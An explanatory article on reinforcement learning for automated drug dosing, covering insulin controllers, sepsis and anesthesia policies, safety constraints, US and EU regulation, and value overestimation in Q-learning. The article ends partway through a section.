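# Reinforcement learning for drug dosing and other medical control: unpredictable actions and how they are prevented

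## How a computer learns to dose a drug

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions from a numerical score of the results. Without being given the right answers, the program tries decisions, or studies records of other people's decisions, and estimates which ones tend to lead to high scores later. Drug dosing is also a series of decisions. A clinician or a pump gives a dose, checks the patient and gives another, and each dose changes the situation in which the next is chosen. In intensive care, dosing is the main use of the method. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* (Liu, See and colleagues, 2020) covers 21 studies from 2010 to 2019, 16 of them about choosing doses.

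A program that learns from scores can choose doses that no clinician expected, and one bad dose can injure a patient. Understanding where such doses come from requires some knowledge of how the program works, and insulin is the easiest example to start with.

### One insulin decision

People with type 1 diabetes cannot make insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which damages the body over years. Too much causes hypoglycemia (low blood glucose), which can lead to coma or death. An artificial pancreas consists of a glucose sensor, an insulin pump, and a program that uses the sensor's readings to control the pump. Fox, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control*, trained such a program on simulated patients. It makes one of its decisions as follows.

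Every five minutes, or 288 times a day, the sensor produces a glucose reading. The program combines it with the earlier readings and insulin doses from the past four hours to form the state, which contains 48 glucose values and 48 doses. The policy, a neural network, turns the state into an action, which is the amount of insulin (zero or more) that the pump delivers over the next five minutes. When the next reading arrives, the program calculates the reward, which is the negative of a risk score. The risk score is 25 at a glucose of 70 mg/dL and also at 280. The usual target range is 70 to 180, so a reading at the bottom of the range is penalized as much as one 100 mg/dL above the top. The score is deliberately asymmetric because low glucose develops quickly.

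The reward matters only while the program is learning. A finished policy needs just the state.

### Return, Q-value and the Bellman equation

The reward at the next reading is a poor guide to whether a dose was right, since insulin has hardly begun to act after five minutes. Training therefore aims at the return, the sum of all later rewards, with each one counting a little less than the one before:

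G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Fox and colleagues used 0.99, which gives a reward four hours (48 steps) away about 62 percent of its full weight. At 0.9 the same reward would get well under one percent, so most of insulin's effect would have little influence on training.

Maximizing the return exactly as defined can also lead to harmful dosing. All the rewards in this design are negative, so the shortest simulation has the highest return, and a simulation stopped when glucose became dangerous. Without a correction, the best policy would have been to harm the virtual patient as quickly as possible. Fox and colleagues had to add a penalty of 100,000 for any run in which glucose went below 10 or above 1,000 mg/dL.

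The Q-value of a dose in a given state is the return that the program expects if it gives that dose now and follows its policy afterwards. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, set out the equation that ties these values together, the Bellman equation. In words, the value of a dose is the reward it earns at once, plus the discounted value of the best dose at the next decision, averaged over the conditions the patient might be in by then. In symbols, for the best possible policy:

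Q\*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[ max over a′ of Q\*(s′, a′) ]

Here s and a are the current state and dose, s′ and a′ are the next state and dose, and E is the average over possible next states. For a policy other than the best one, the value of the dose the policy would choose next replaces the maximum.

The equation is useful because it turns a question about the next several hours into a question about the next five minutes. Q-learning, the classic algorithm, starts with guesses and repairs them one step at a time:

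Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Suppose the current guess for a dose's Q-value is −200. The program gives that dose, receives a reward of −10 and arrives in a state where the best available dose has a Q-value of −150. The new estimate for the first dose is −10 + 0.99 × (−150) = −158.5. With a learning rate α of 0.1, the guess moves a tenth of the way there, to about −195.9. The −150 is also a guess, and because the program always uses the highest guess among the available doses, it can overestimate their value. With a simple table of states and doses, Q-learning does converge on the true values, but only if it visits every combination of state and dose infinitely often, which is impossible with a real patient.

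Many dosing systems use a variant called the actor-critic method, in which one network (the critic) estimates Q-values and a second (the actor) is the policy. The method can handle doses on a continuous scale. Fox and colleagues first tried a few fixed doses but abandoned this as impractical, because insulin needs vary so much over a day and a large dose at the wrong time is dangerous.

### Learning online and offline

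All of these updates need experience, which the program can get in two ways. In online learning it chooses the doses itself, in a patient or a simulator, and learns from what follows. It must sometimes try a dose other than the one that currently looks best, because another may work better. *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Yu, Liu and Nemati, 2019) describes the simplest method, which is to choose at random a small fraction of the time. This is harmless in a video game, but with insulin it means giving somebody a random dose. *Patient-specific deep offline artificial pancreas for blood glucose regulation* (2026) adds that a half-trained program may give far too much insulin for the short-term reward of a better glucose level. Online learning of insulin doses therefore usually takes place in a simulator.

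In offline learning, or batch learning, the program learns only from records of past treatment. The clinicians who made the decisions in those records are called the behavior policy. Most hospital research uses offline learning because the training puts no patient at risk. However, the program can never give a dose to check whether its estimate was right.

### Three recurring tasks

Most of the research is on insulin dosing, sepsis treatment, or anesthesia. Insulin dosing controls blood glucose, and researchers usually judge it by the share of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL.

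Sepsis is a disordered response to infection that makes organs fail. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) describes how clinicians raise low blood pressure with intravenous fluids and vasopressors to restore the blood supply to the organs, though too much fluid can also injure them. Treatment controls blood pressure, but the reward is often based on survival. Riachi and colleagues cite a system that scored +100 if the patient lived and −100 if the patient died, with no rewards in between, so it had to learn the value of every dose from one final score. *Reinforcement Learning for Intraoperative Hypotension Management* (2026), which deals with low pressure during surgery rather than sepsis, combines rewards based on patient outcome and blood pressure. Its policy picks from 25 actions (five levels of fluid times five of vasopressor). It gains 15 points if the patient avoids kidney injury over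 the next three days and loses 15 if not. It also loses 1.75 points whenever mean arterial pressure drops below 65 mm Hg or a fifth below the patient's normal.

In anesthesia, the drug is usually propofol, a sedative that runs continuously into a vein. The controlled quantity is the bispectral index, a score from 0 to 100 that a monitor calculates from the brain's electrical activity. Lower scores mean deeper sedation. Studies reviewed in *A Systematic Literature Review of Precision Anesthesia Through Machine Learning* (2025) use a target range of 40 to 60.

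### Why bodies are hard to control

Drugs take time to start working, and their effects continue after that. Rapid-acting insulin starts to work after 10 to 15 minutes and peaks after one to two hours, according to *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* (Al-Dhaleai, Khan and colleagues, 2026). The glucose sensor adds a further delay because it sits in the fluid under the skin rather than in the blood.

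This is more awkward for reinforcement learning than it may look. The theory assumes that the state contains everything that matters for what happens next (the Markov assumption). Take two people with a glucose of 180, one with five units of insulin still working and one with none. They are heading for very different places, and a policy that receives only the current reading has to treat them alike. Basu, Legault and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of using Reinforcement Learning in Precision Drug Dosing*, complain that most earlier work on glucose made this mistake. Their remedy is to add one number to the state, a running total of past doses that fades by a constant factor λ at each step:

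active dose now = λ × (active dose one step ago) + (last dose given)

A policy with this extra number did about as well as one with a memory of the whole history, and it needed much less computation. However, the test used only one randomly chosen virtual patient. The formula also accounts for how a drug lingers but not for its delay, so the total is highest right after the dose, when real insulin has barely started to act. The four-hour history that Fox and colleagues used is clumsier but requires fewer assumptions.

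Much of the patient's state is hidden from the policy. The simulated patient in the work of Fox and colleagues has 13 internal variables, but the policy receives only one noisy glucose reading and the record of its own doses, with no information about meals.

Patients also differ widely. Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues (2014), in *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*, built virtual adults to match the real population. These virtual adults' daily insulin needs range from 0.27 to 1.19 units per kilogram, and one unit covers 7 to 30 grams of carbohydrate. How long insulin lasts also varies, from 2 to 8 hours according to *An Improved PID Algorithm Based on Insulin-on-Board Estimate for Blood Glucose Control*.

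A controller cannot take back a dose. It can stop the pump, but the insulin already under the skin will still act, and the only remedy is to raise glucose by other means, such as sugar.

### Insulin stacking

Because insulin acts after a delay and cannot be withdrawn once given, the result can be insulin stacking, in which several corrections are given before the first has taken full effect. In a worked example from the UCSF Diabetes Teaching Center, glucose is 250 mg/dL, the target is 110 mg/dL, and one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL, so the correction is (250 − 110) / 50 = 2.8 units.

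Suppose that a controller repeats this calculation every half hour, and that glucose falls slowly, to 240 and then 220, because the insulin has only begun to act. A second controller does the same calculation but subtracts insulin that is still active. It estimates that amount with the straight-line rule that *Novel Bluetooth-Enabled Tubeless Insulin Pump* (Ly, Layne and colleagues, 2018) describes for their company's pump, with insulin lasting four hours. For simplicity, both controllers get the same readings.

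| Time | Glucose (mg/dL) | Dose from glucose alone | Dose after subtracting active insulin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 min | 250 | 2.8 units | 2.8 units |
| 30 min | 240 | 2.6 units | 0.15 units |
| 60 min | 220 | 2.2 units | 0 |
| Total | | 7.6 units | 2.95 units |

Each dose in the third column is the textbook dose for the reading beside it, but after an hour the first controller's patient still has about 6.6 units of insulin active. That is enough to lower glucose by about 330 mg/dL, and the reading is only 220. The patient would be in serious danger long before glucose fell to zero. A controller that acts every five minutes can make this error twelve times an hour.

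People also make the mistake of stacking insulin doses. The American Diabetes Association's *Insulin Dose Correction Case Study* (2023) addresses a school nurse's worry about stacking and describes corrections three hours apart as safe because most of the earlier dose has gone by then. *An international position statement on practical approaches for inpatient continuous glucose monitoring* (Olsen, Spanakis and colleagues, 2026) reports that fear of stacking has held back the use of continuous glucose sensors in hospitals.

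### The conventional controllers

Proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control can automate insulin delivery without machine learning. It sets the dose from the gap between glucose and its target, the sum of that gap over time, and how fast the gap is changing.

dose = K₁ × (gap now) + K₂ × (sum of past gaps) + K₃ × (rate of change)

Engineers tune the three constants. The method is simple and easy to inspect, and Fox and colleagues describe it as the most common core of commercial systems at the time. But it only reacts to glucose readings, and by the time a meal shows up in them, it is late to start insulin that peaks in an hour or two. These systems therefore rely on users to announce meals. Without extra safeguards, the systems can also overshoot into hypoglycemia.

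Model predictive control (MPC) uses a set of equations for the patient to predict glucose under different sequences of future doses, then picks the sequence that keeps glucose closest to target within fixed limits. The pump gives only the first dose, and the controller recalculates at the next reading. The forecast includes insulin that has been given but has not yet taken full effect, so MPC accounts for stacking directly, provided that the equations fit the patient. Al-Dhaleai and colleagues cite a randomized crossover study in which MPC kept people in range 74.4 percent of the time, against 63.7 percent for PID. Time below 70 did not differ significantly, so the gain came from less time above range.

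A learned policy does its planning during training and needs no equations for the patient. It might also learn a patient's habits, such as regular mealtimes. Some people who find these advantages convincing still use MPC as a trusted source of doses, and keep the learned policy's doses close to them.

### The virtual patients

Nearly all the insulin work starts in the UVA/Padova simulator, a set of equations for how glucose and insulin move through the gut, liver, blood and tissues. Each virtual patient is one set of values for the constants in those equations. In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration accepted the simulator in place of animal tests for insulin controllers. That version had 100 virtual adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children, but many reinforcement learning studies use an open-source version with 30 virtual patients.

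*Diabetes Technology* (2012) reports that simulating a day takes less than two seconds. Fox and colleagues compared controllers over 2.1 million simulated hours, or about 240 years, which would take about two days to compute at that speed. Their learned policy cut the total time in hypoglycemia from 4,610 days under a baseline controller to 6 days.

The value of such a figure depends on what the equations leave out. Dalla Man and colleagues cautioned that the 2008 and 2013 versions of the UVA/Padova simulator were valid only for a single meal, because their virtual patients did not change over time. Real insulin sensitivity shifts through the day, but *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* (2026) notes that the simulated patients had the same glucose curve after an identical lunch and dinner. Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues extended the simulator's range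 to a single day in *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (2018). A policy trained on the older equations, even for simulated years, gets no practice with a patient whose insulin sensitivity changes.

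## What a dosing controller must guarantee

A reward ranks results from better to worse but does not rule out any dose, so a dosing controller needs separate limits. Clinicians supply most of the numbers for these limits. It is harder to write the limits in a form that a program can enforce and a regulator can check.

### Clinical limits

Glucose below 70 mg/dL is low enough that a person should usually take some sugar. Below 54 the brain is short of fuel, and the person may be too confused to deal with it. No controller can keep everyone between 70 and 180 all day, so an international panel of diabetes specialists agreed in 2019 on how much time outside that range is acceptable. These are the targets for most adults with type 1 diabetes:

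| Glucose (mg/dL) | Target share of time | Time per day |
|---|---|---|
| Below 54 | Less than 1% | Less than 15 minutes |
| Below 70 (including below 54) | Less than 4% | Less than 1 hour |
| 70 to 180 | More than 70% | More than 16 hours 48 minutes |
| Above 180 (including above 250) | Less than 25% | Less than 6 hours |
| Above 250 | Less than 5% | Less than 1 hour 12 minutes |

For older people and others at high risk from hypoglycemia, the panel tightened the limit on time below 70 mg/dL to 1 percent and lowered the target for time in range to 50 percent.

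In anesthesia, a patient whose bispectral index is above 60 may become aware of the operation, and one whose index is below 40 is more deeply sedated than most surgery requires. But the index only estimates the depth of sedation, so a controller could hold it at 50 while the patient was sedated more lightly or more deeply than that reading suggests. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), tells manufacturers to consider how other drugs, movement and electrical surgical tools affect the reading.

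The traditional floor for mean arterial pressure in sepsis is 65 mm Hg. *Artificial intelligence in health care* says that a single target for every patient increasingly looks wrong, so even this well-known number is a doubtful basis for an absolute rule.

Doses also need limits. The FDA suggests limiting the size of a dose, its rate of change, and the total over time, including any drug that the body has not yet responded to. In the insulin stacking example, only a limit on active insulin would have stopped the second dose. A cap of 3 units per dose would have allowed all three doses (2.8, 2.6 and 2.2 units), and so would a limit on sudden changes, because each dose was close to the one before.

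A limit on sudden dose changes also has to suit the drug. An insulin pump should stop at once when glucose is falling fast, so the limit for insulin should apply only to increases. Abruptly stopping a vasopressor can make blood pressure collapse, so the limit for vasopressors should apply to both increases and decreases.

### Three mathematical forms of a limit

The simplest form limits an average. Let c be 1 at every five-minute step where glucose is below 54 mg/dL, and 0 otherwise. A target of 1 percent then becomes

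E[ c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₂₈₇ ] ≤ 2.88

where E is the average over patients and days, and 2.88 is 1 percent of the 288 steps in a day. A learning problem with a limit of this kind is a constrained Markov decision process: the program maximizes reward while the expected total of a separate safety cost stays under a limit. Researchers like this form because the cost adds up over time just as reward does. The program can learn a Q-value for the cost with the same Bellman equation.

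A controller can meet an average target while treating one patient badly. Suppose 19 of 20 patients spend no time below 54, and one spends 18 percent of the time there, which is more than four hours a day. The mean is 18 / 20 = 0.9 percent, so the controller meets its 1 percent target. It would fail a stricter target of 0.5 percent, but it would still pass if that one patient spent 9 percent of the time below 54. The remedy is to apply the limit to each patient separately, or to the average of the worst-off few. In the first example, the worst-off 5 percent is one patient, whose 18 percent is well over the limit.

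Even a separate limit for each patient applies to an average over time. Clinicians usually calculate these percentages from about two weeks of sensor data, and 1 percent of two weeks is 3.4 hours. A patient could spend all 3.4 hours below 54 in one night while asleep. A reading of 53 also adds as much to the sum as a reading of 30. If the program discounts the cost as it discounts reward, with a discount factor of 0.99, a low 12 hours away has less than a quarter of its full weight.

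A stricter form applies at every step:

glucose at step t ≥ 54, for every t

Keeping glucose above a limit at every step is closer to what a patient would want, but no insulin controller can guarantee it, because insulin only lowers glucose. If somebody takes insulin for a large meal and then goes for a run, glucose can drop below 54 mg/dL even with the pump switched off. Limits at every step work much better for doses, because the program sets those itself, and "never more than 3 units at once" takes one line of code. To enforce a limit on glucose, the program has to forecast each dose's effect, so the guarantee depends on how accurate the forecast is.

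The remaining form accepts a small risk, δ, and states it openly:

P( glucose ≥ 54 at every step of the day ) ≥ 1 − δ

With δ = 0.01, at most one day in a hundred may include a reading below 54. It matters a great deal whether the probability covers the whole day or a single step. If steps were independent, a controller that is safe with probability 99.9 percent at each of a day's 288 steps would be safe for the whole day with probability 0.999²⁸⁸, or about 0.75, so one day in four would include a violation. Real glucose readings are not independent, and violations come in runs, so fewer days include a violation but the episodes last longer.

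Probabilities this small are also hard to verify. By a standard rule of thumb, it takes about 3,000 patient-days without a single case to show with 95 percent confidence that an event happens on fewer than one day in a thousand. That is equivalent to treating a hundred patients for a month, all with the same version of the policy.

### Safety while the program is still learning

Any of these limits can apply to the finished policy alone or to every version of it along the way. If π₀ is the policy before training and π₁, π₂ and so on are the versions after each update, the stronger requirement is that

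πₖ meets the limit, for every k = 0, 1, 2, …

A simulator does not need this guarantee. A program that explored at random in just 1 percent of its 288 daily decisions would give a person about three random doses of insulin every day, however good its final policy turned out to be.

The requirement covers the initial policy, π₀, so learning in a patient has to start from something already safe, such as a conventional controller or a policy trained elsewhere. The program also cannot learn how dangerous a dose is by giving it. That knowledge has to come from equations for the patient, old records or a clinician's rule, and an error in any of these becomes an error in the safety limit. Training in a simulator first avoids most of the risk, but if the policy continues to adapt in patients, the requirement applies from the first real dose.

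### A hazard analysis for a sepsis policy

Dosing limits are harder to write for sepsis treatment than for insulin, because experts disagree about the right treatment and there is no good simulator. The best-known attempt concerns the AI Clinician, a policy that recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressor. According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, its developers trained it on 17,083 intensive care patients' records, which were divided into four-hour blocks. For each block, the policy assigns the patient to one of 750 states.

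Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, examined it with a safety engineering method called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems). The method derives requirements for the model from hazards in the clinic, then tests whether the model meets them. They used expert opinion and the literature to define four situations in which a particular choice would give too little or too much of one of the drugs. They then counted how often these situations arose in 984,269 recorded decision points, and how often clinicians made the hazardous choice.

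| Patient's condition (pressures in mm Hg) | Hazardous decision | Times the condition occurred | Clinicians chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean arterial pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 29,089 | 54% |
| Mean arterial pressure above 95 | Maximum vasopressor (over 0.65 µg/kg/min) | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| Mean arterial pressure of 55 or less, central venous pressure of 5 or less | No fluid | 661 | 54% |
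| Mean arterial pressure of 75 or more, over 10 liters of accumulated fluid, central venous pressure of 15 or more | Maximum fluid (over 240 mL an hour) | 9,409 | 37% |

Festor and colleagues used central venous pressure, the pressure in the large veins near the heart, as a guide to how much fluid is in the circulation, though they admitted that it is a poor one. Because there are no agreed thresholds for low or high blood pressure, they repeated the comparison across a range of them. The AI Clinician made fewer hazardous decisions than the clinicians in three of the situations. In the rare situation with low venous pressure, the difference was not statistically significant.

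They then retrained the policy with a penalty of 30 points, chosen by trial and error, for each hazardous decision. The original reward had depended only on whether the patient was alive after 90 days. Clinicians had made 21,489 hazardous decisions, about 2.2 percent of the total. The original policy chose them 20,079 times and the retrained policy 18,929 times, 12 percent fewer than the clinicians.

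This is a modest improvement for a policy that was explicitly penalized for these decisions during training. The policy still made a hazardous choice about once in every 52 decisions, because a penalty doesn't rule out a dose when the estimated survival benefit outweighs it. The coarse states probably contribute too, since a state that groups pressures of 50 and 60 together gets the same dose for both. A rule that blocked the four combinations would have brought the count to zero.

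It is less clear whether such a rule would be good for patients. Clinicians who left low pressure untreated tended to do so in less sick patients, and may have judged that these patients could tolerate it. Some records probably came from people at the end of life. After certain kinds of brain hemorrhage, doctors raise blood pressure above normal on purpose. Festor and colleagues did not test whether the decisions they labeled hazardous led to worse outcomes, and they list further hazards that a complete system would need to cover, such as giving fluid quickly to someone with heart failure. Each of the four situations also concerns a single decision, so a policy that swung between high and low doses every four hours could pass all four checks.

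*Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* argues that assurance methods such as AMLAS, which start from the properties of the model, do not fully cover how clinicians and the program work together. This interaction is a large part of the risk when a system only recommends doses.

### US rules for controllers

US law has a category for insulin controllers, the interoperable automated glycemic controller. The FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) defines it as a device that calculates drug doses from glucose and other measurements and commands a connected pump to deliver them. The agency created the category (21 CFR 862.1356) in December 2019 for Tandem Diabetes Care's Control-IQ. These controllers are in class II, the middle of three risk classes. A manufacturer can therefore apply through the shorter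 510(k) process, by showing that a new controller meets a list of special controls and is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA's *510(k) Clearance Letter* (2026) of February 3 cleared a Medtronic algorithm for predicted low glucose under this category.

Several of the special controls bear directly on a learned policy:

- The manufacturer needs clinical data that represent the intended users and realistic situations. It also needs data for each type of insulin, or a justification for leaving them out.
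- A traceability analysis must show that the design adequately controls every hazard, and that the manufacturer has validated every control in the final design.
- Treatment must stay safe when the controller loses contact with the sensor or pump, and when it receives data outside the specified bounds.
- The controller must store a record of its commands, malfunctions, alarms and lost connections.
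- The label must warn against use in children except where evidence shows that it is safe for them.

The rule sets no glucose threshold or maximum dose and does not mention machine learning. Manufacturers propose the limits and the evidence, and the FDA decides whether they are appropriate. The consensus targets are therefore a clinical benchmark rather than a legal one.

The Omnipod 5, a tubeless insulin pump, has a fallback that sets such a limit. According to an FDA document that Innolitics republishes, after 20 minutes without sensor data the pump delivers no more than the preprogrammed background rate of insulin, regardless of what the dosing algorithm would have chosen.

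For other drugs, the main document is the FDA's 2023 guidance on physiologic closed-loop control devices, which monitor the body and adjust treatment automatically. It covers anesthesia and blood pressure as well as insulin. The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer who ignores it has to justify another approach. Besides the dose limits, the agency recommends a fallback mode for faults, clear conditions for starting and stopping automatic control, and tests under the worst conditions the manufacturer can reasonably foresee. Those tests should cover differences between patients and changes within one patient.

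Some of the hazards in the guidance are easy to miss. A controller that holds blood pressure steady by giving more and more drug can keep the patient monitor's alarm from sounding, so nobody notices that the patient is getting worse. Another hazard can arise when a controller applies a dosing rule more often than the clinical study did. If the study adjusted an infusion once an hour, for example, the manufacturer should examine how more frequent adjustments affect safety.

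The FDA also recommends IEC 60601-1-10, an international standard for developing these controllers. Under it, manufacturers specify how the controller responds, such as how quickly it reaches the target, how far it overshoots, and how far from the target it settles. The standard also covers disturbances, fallback modes, alarms and logs. The response measures come from conventional control engineering. A company can determine them for a neural network by testing it, but it cannot derive them from the network's equations as it often can for a PID controller.

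The guidance covers machine learning itself only briefly. The agency asks companies to describe the model, the training process and the data, and to explain how the patients in those data represent the intended users. It makes no other specific recommendations and tells companies to discuss their design and test plans with it before applying.

### EU rules and their dates

Manis (2026) explains in *Dispositivi medici che utilizzano l'intelligenza artificiale* that two EU laws apply to medical devices that use AI, the Medical Device Regulation (MDR, Regulation 2017/745) and the AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689). The MDR already applies, and its classification rules list closed-loop systems as an example of class III, the highest risk class. An independent body therefore has to assess an automatic dosing controller before it goes on sale. The same controller is put in a more demanding class in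 Europe than in the United States.

Under the AI Act, an AI system that is itself a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the device needs an independent assessment. Its provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of training data, keep logs, allow for human oversight, and show that the system is accurate and robust.

These duties do not apply to medical devices yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It moved the start date for AI in medical devices from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026 only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had been published, according to the European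 Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updates.

The amendment also lets the European Commission limit duties under the AI Act where a law such as the MDR already gives equal protection. Manufacturers had wanted more, and in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) MedTech Europe complains that industrial AI won an exemption and medical devices did not. Whether devices will get one is still undecided, because the EU is also revising the MDR. In *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), the German testing association TÜV-Verband warned that the revision could take medical devices out of the AI Act altogether.

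### Controllers that keep learning after approval

Most of these rules are written for devices that do not change after the manufacturer tests them. The US special controls require validation "in the final device design", but a policy that keeps updating itself while it treats patients has no final design.

The FDA handles changes to AI devices in general through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes three parts of the plan: the changes the manufacturer intends to make, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. The agency reviews the plan with the original application, and changes covered by the plan then need no new application. Other changes can still require one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*,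 2025).

A plan of this kind suits a policy that the manufacturer retrains in batches. The manufacturer could promise to retrain twice a year on new records, test each version on the same virtual patients, and release it only if time below 54 mg/dL did not rise in any age group. A policy that adjusts itself every night in each patient is much harder to cover, because the plan would have to describe changes that nobody has seen yet, and an automatic test would have to approve each new version before it gave a dose.

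The AI Act takes a similar approach. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but under Article 43, if a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider defined and documented at the first assessment do not count as one. Article 15 also requires safeguards against feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the inputs of later operations. An insulin policy that learns from the results of its own doses has this problem.

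A manufacturer could also let the policy learn freely and place fixed limits around it, such as a maximum dose, a cap on active insulin and a fallback mode. Regulators could then review the limits once. But the manufacturer would have to show that the limits keep patients safe under any policy the system might learn, however bad.

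## Why learning by trial and error produces erratic doses

A learned policy can go wrong in several ways that need different remedies. The most obvious danger is inherent in trial and error, which involves trying doses whose effects are unknown.

### Exploration

The soft actor-critic algorithm (SAC), which Fox and colleagues used, explores at every step by drawing the next dose at random from a bell curve that its policy network produces. The training objective includes a bonus for a wide curve, to keep the policy from settling on one dose too early.

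To limit these draws, Fox and colleagues capped each dose at roughly the insulin for a normal meal and made half of the network's output range mean "no insulin". When they removed the no-insulin half for one virtual child, the share of ten-day test runs with a catastrophic failure (glucose below 5 mg/dL, from which recovery is very unlikely) rose from 0 to 6.6 percent. The cap did not limit the total of several doses, so doses could still stack.

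Real patients could not go through the training needed to learn from scratch. It took about 16.5 simulated years per patient. If training stopped at any point in the first 1,000 days, more than 17 percent of test runs failed catastrophically, even though the program no longer explored during tests.

### The best-looking dose is usually overrated

Suppose ten doses have the same true value in some state, and the program's estimate of each has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the program picks the dose with the highest estimate, which is usually one whose error is positive.

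The size of this effect follows from the normal distribution. If Φ(x) is the probability that one error is below x, the probability that all ten are below x is Φ(x)¹⁰. The average of the largest error is then

E[max] = ∫ x · 10 · φ(x) · Φ(x)⁹ dx ≈ 1.54

where φ is the bell curve itself. The winning dose looks 1.54 points better than it is. With two doses the figure is 0.56, and with 25, the number of choices in the policy for low pressure during surgery, it is 1.97. If the standard deviation were 20 points, all of these figures would be 20 times larger.

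*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) proves that errors in the value estimates can push the maximum upward even when the estimates are right on average. The errors can come from a noisy environment, an imperfect network or any other source, and they need not be independent. Overestimation is worst when all actions have the same true value, according to *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025). If one dose were 10 points better than the rest, errors of about 1 would almost never change which dose has the highest estimate. Dosing is often close to the worst case, because doses such as 2.0 and 2.1 units of insulin have nearly the same effect.

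More data reduces the overestimation, but slowly. For a simple problem with k choices, *ADDQ* (2025) proves that the overestimation after n training runs is at least of the order σ√(k log k)/√n, where σ is the noise in the rewards. Halving this bound takes four times as many runs, and adding more doses to choose from raises it.

Online learning eventually corrects the estimate for an overrated dose, but only after a patient receives that dose and the result is worse than estimated. Underrated doses do less damage because taking the maximum leaves them out. Lee (2026), in *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning*, derived separate bounds for overestimates and underestimates, and the bound for underestimates was tighter. These are upper bounds, so a particular training run may not show the difference.

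### How the Bellman update passes the error back

Q-learning uses the highest estimate in the next state to calculate the value of the current dose, so an error in the maximum moves back one step with every update. Let m be the amount that the noisy maximum adds at each state, 1.54 in the example. One step before the final decision, a dose's value is too high by γm. A step earlier it is too high by γm from its own maximum plus γ²m from the one after. Going back k steps gives

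error = γm + γ²m + … + γᵏm = γm · (1 − γᵏ) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99 and a decision every five minutes, the error is about 17 points one hour before the end, 58 points four hours before, and 144 points a day before. Even earlier, it levels off at about 152 points, roughly a hundred times the original error.

This calculation exaggerates the effect, because real noise shrinks as data accumulate. But *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* describes a very similar test, in which random noise with a mean of zero was added to the Q-values at every update. The estimates settled above the true values, but the noise made little difference when the update used the average over the policy's doses instead of the maximum.

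Overestimated Q-values can change the policy because the errors are uneven. If every value were too high by the same amount, the ranking of doses would stay the same. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* shows larger errors where the sampled states are farther apart. A poorly explored state can therefore look better than a familiar one, and the policy will choose doses that move the patient toward it.

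Actor-critic methods never calculate an explicit maximum, so it was unclear whether they had the problem until Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) proved, under mild assumptions, that they do in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*. The actor shifts toward whatever the critic rates highest, which has much the same effect as taking a maximum. This can create a feedback loop in which the critic overrates a poor dose, the actor moves toward it, and the critic's next targets are calculated as if the policy will give that dose.

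### Taking the lower of two estimates

The remedy that Fujimoto and colleagues proposed, clipped double Q-learning, is now standard. The program trains two critics, Q₁ and Q₂, and uses the lower of their two estimates for the next dose:

target = r + γ · min( Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′) )

In the ten-dose example, suppose the program picks the dose with the highest Q₁. That estimate is 1.54 too high on average. If Q₂ has independent errors, its estimate of the same dose is right on average, and the lower of the two estimates is about 0.05 too low on average. Fujimoto and colleagues prefer a small underestimate to an overestimate because a policy avoids underrated doses and so does not pass their errors on. Using the lower estimate also favors states for which the program has reliable estimates, because the minimum is lower when the two critics disagree more.

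The assumption that the two critics' errors are independent is weak, because both critics learn from the same experience and the same targets. If their errors were identical, the full 1.54 would remain. The method greatly reduced overestimation in simulated walking robots, but two networks with no data on a state can easily be wrong in the same direction. *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems* (Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues, 2024) attributes SAC's drastic actions in its experiments to overestimated returns, even though its version of SAC already took the lower of two estimates. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) points out that such remedies mainly address bias in the target, while other causes of instability have been studied less.

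### States that the network has rarely seen

A neural network produces a Q-value even for a dose that nobody has tried, whereas a table of Q-values has no entry for it. The network fits a curve to the examples it has, and beyond them the curve continues in whatever direction the fit happens to take.

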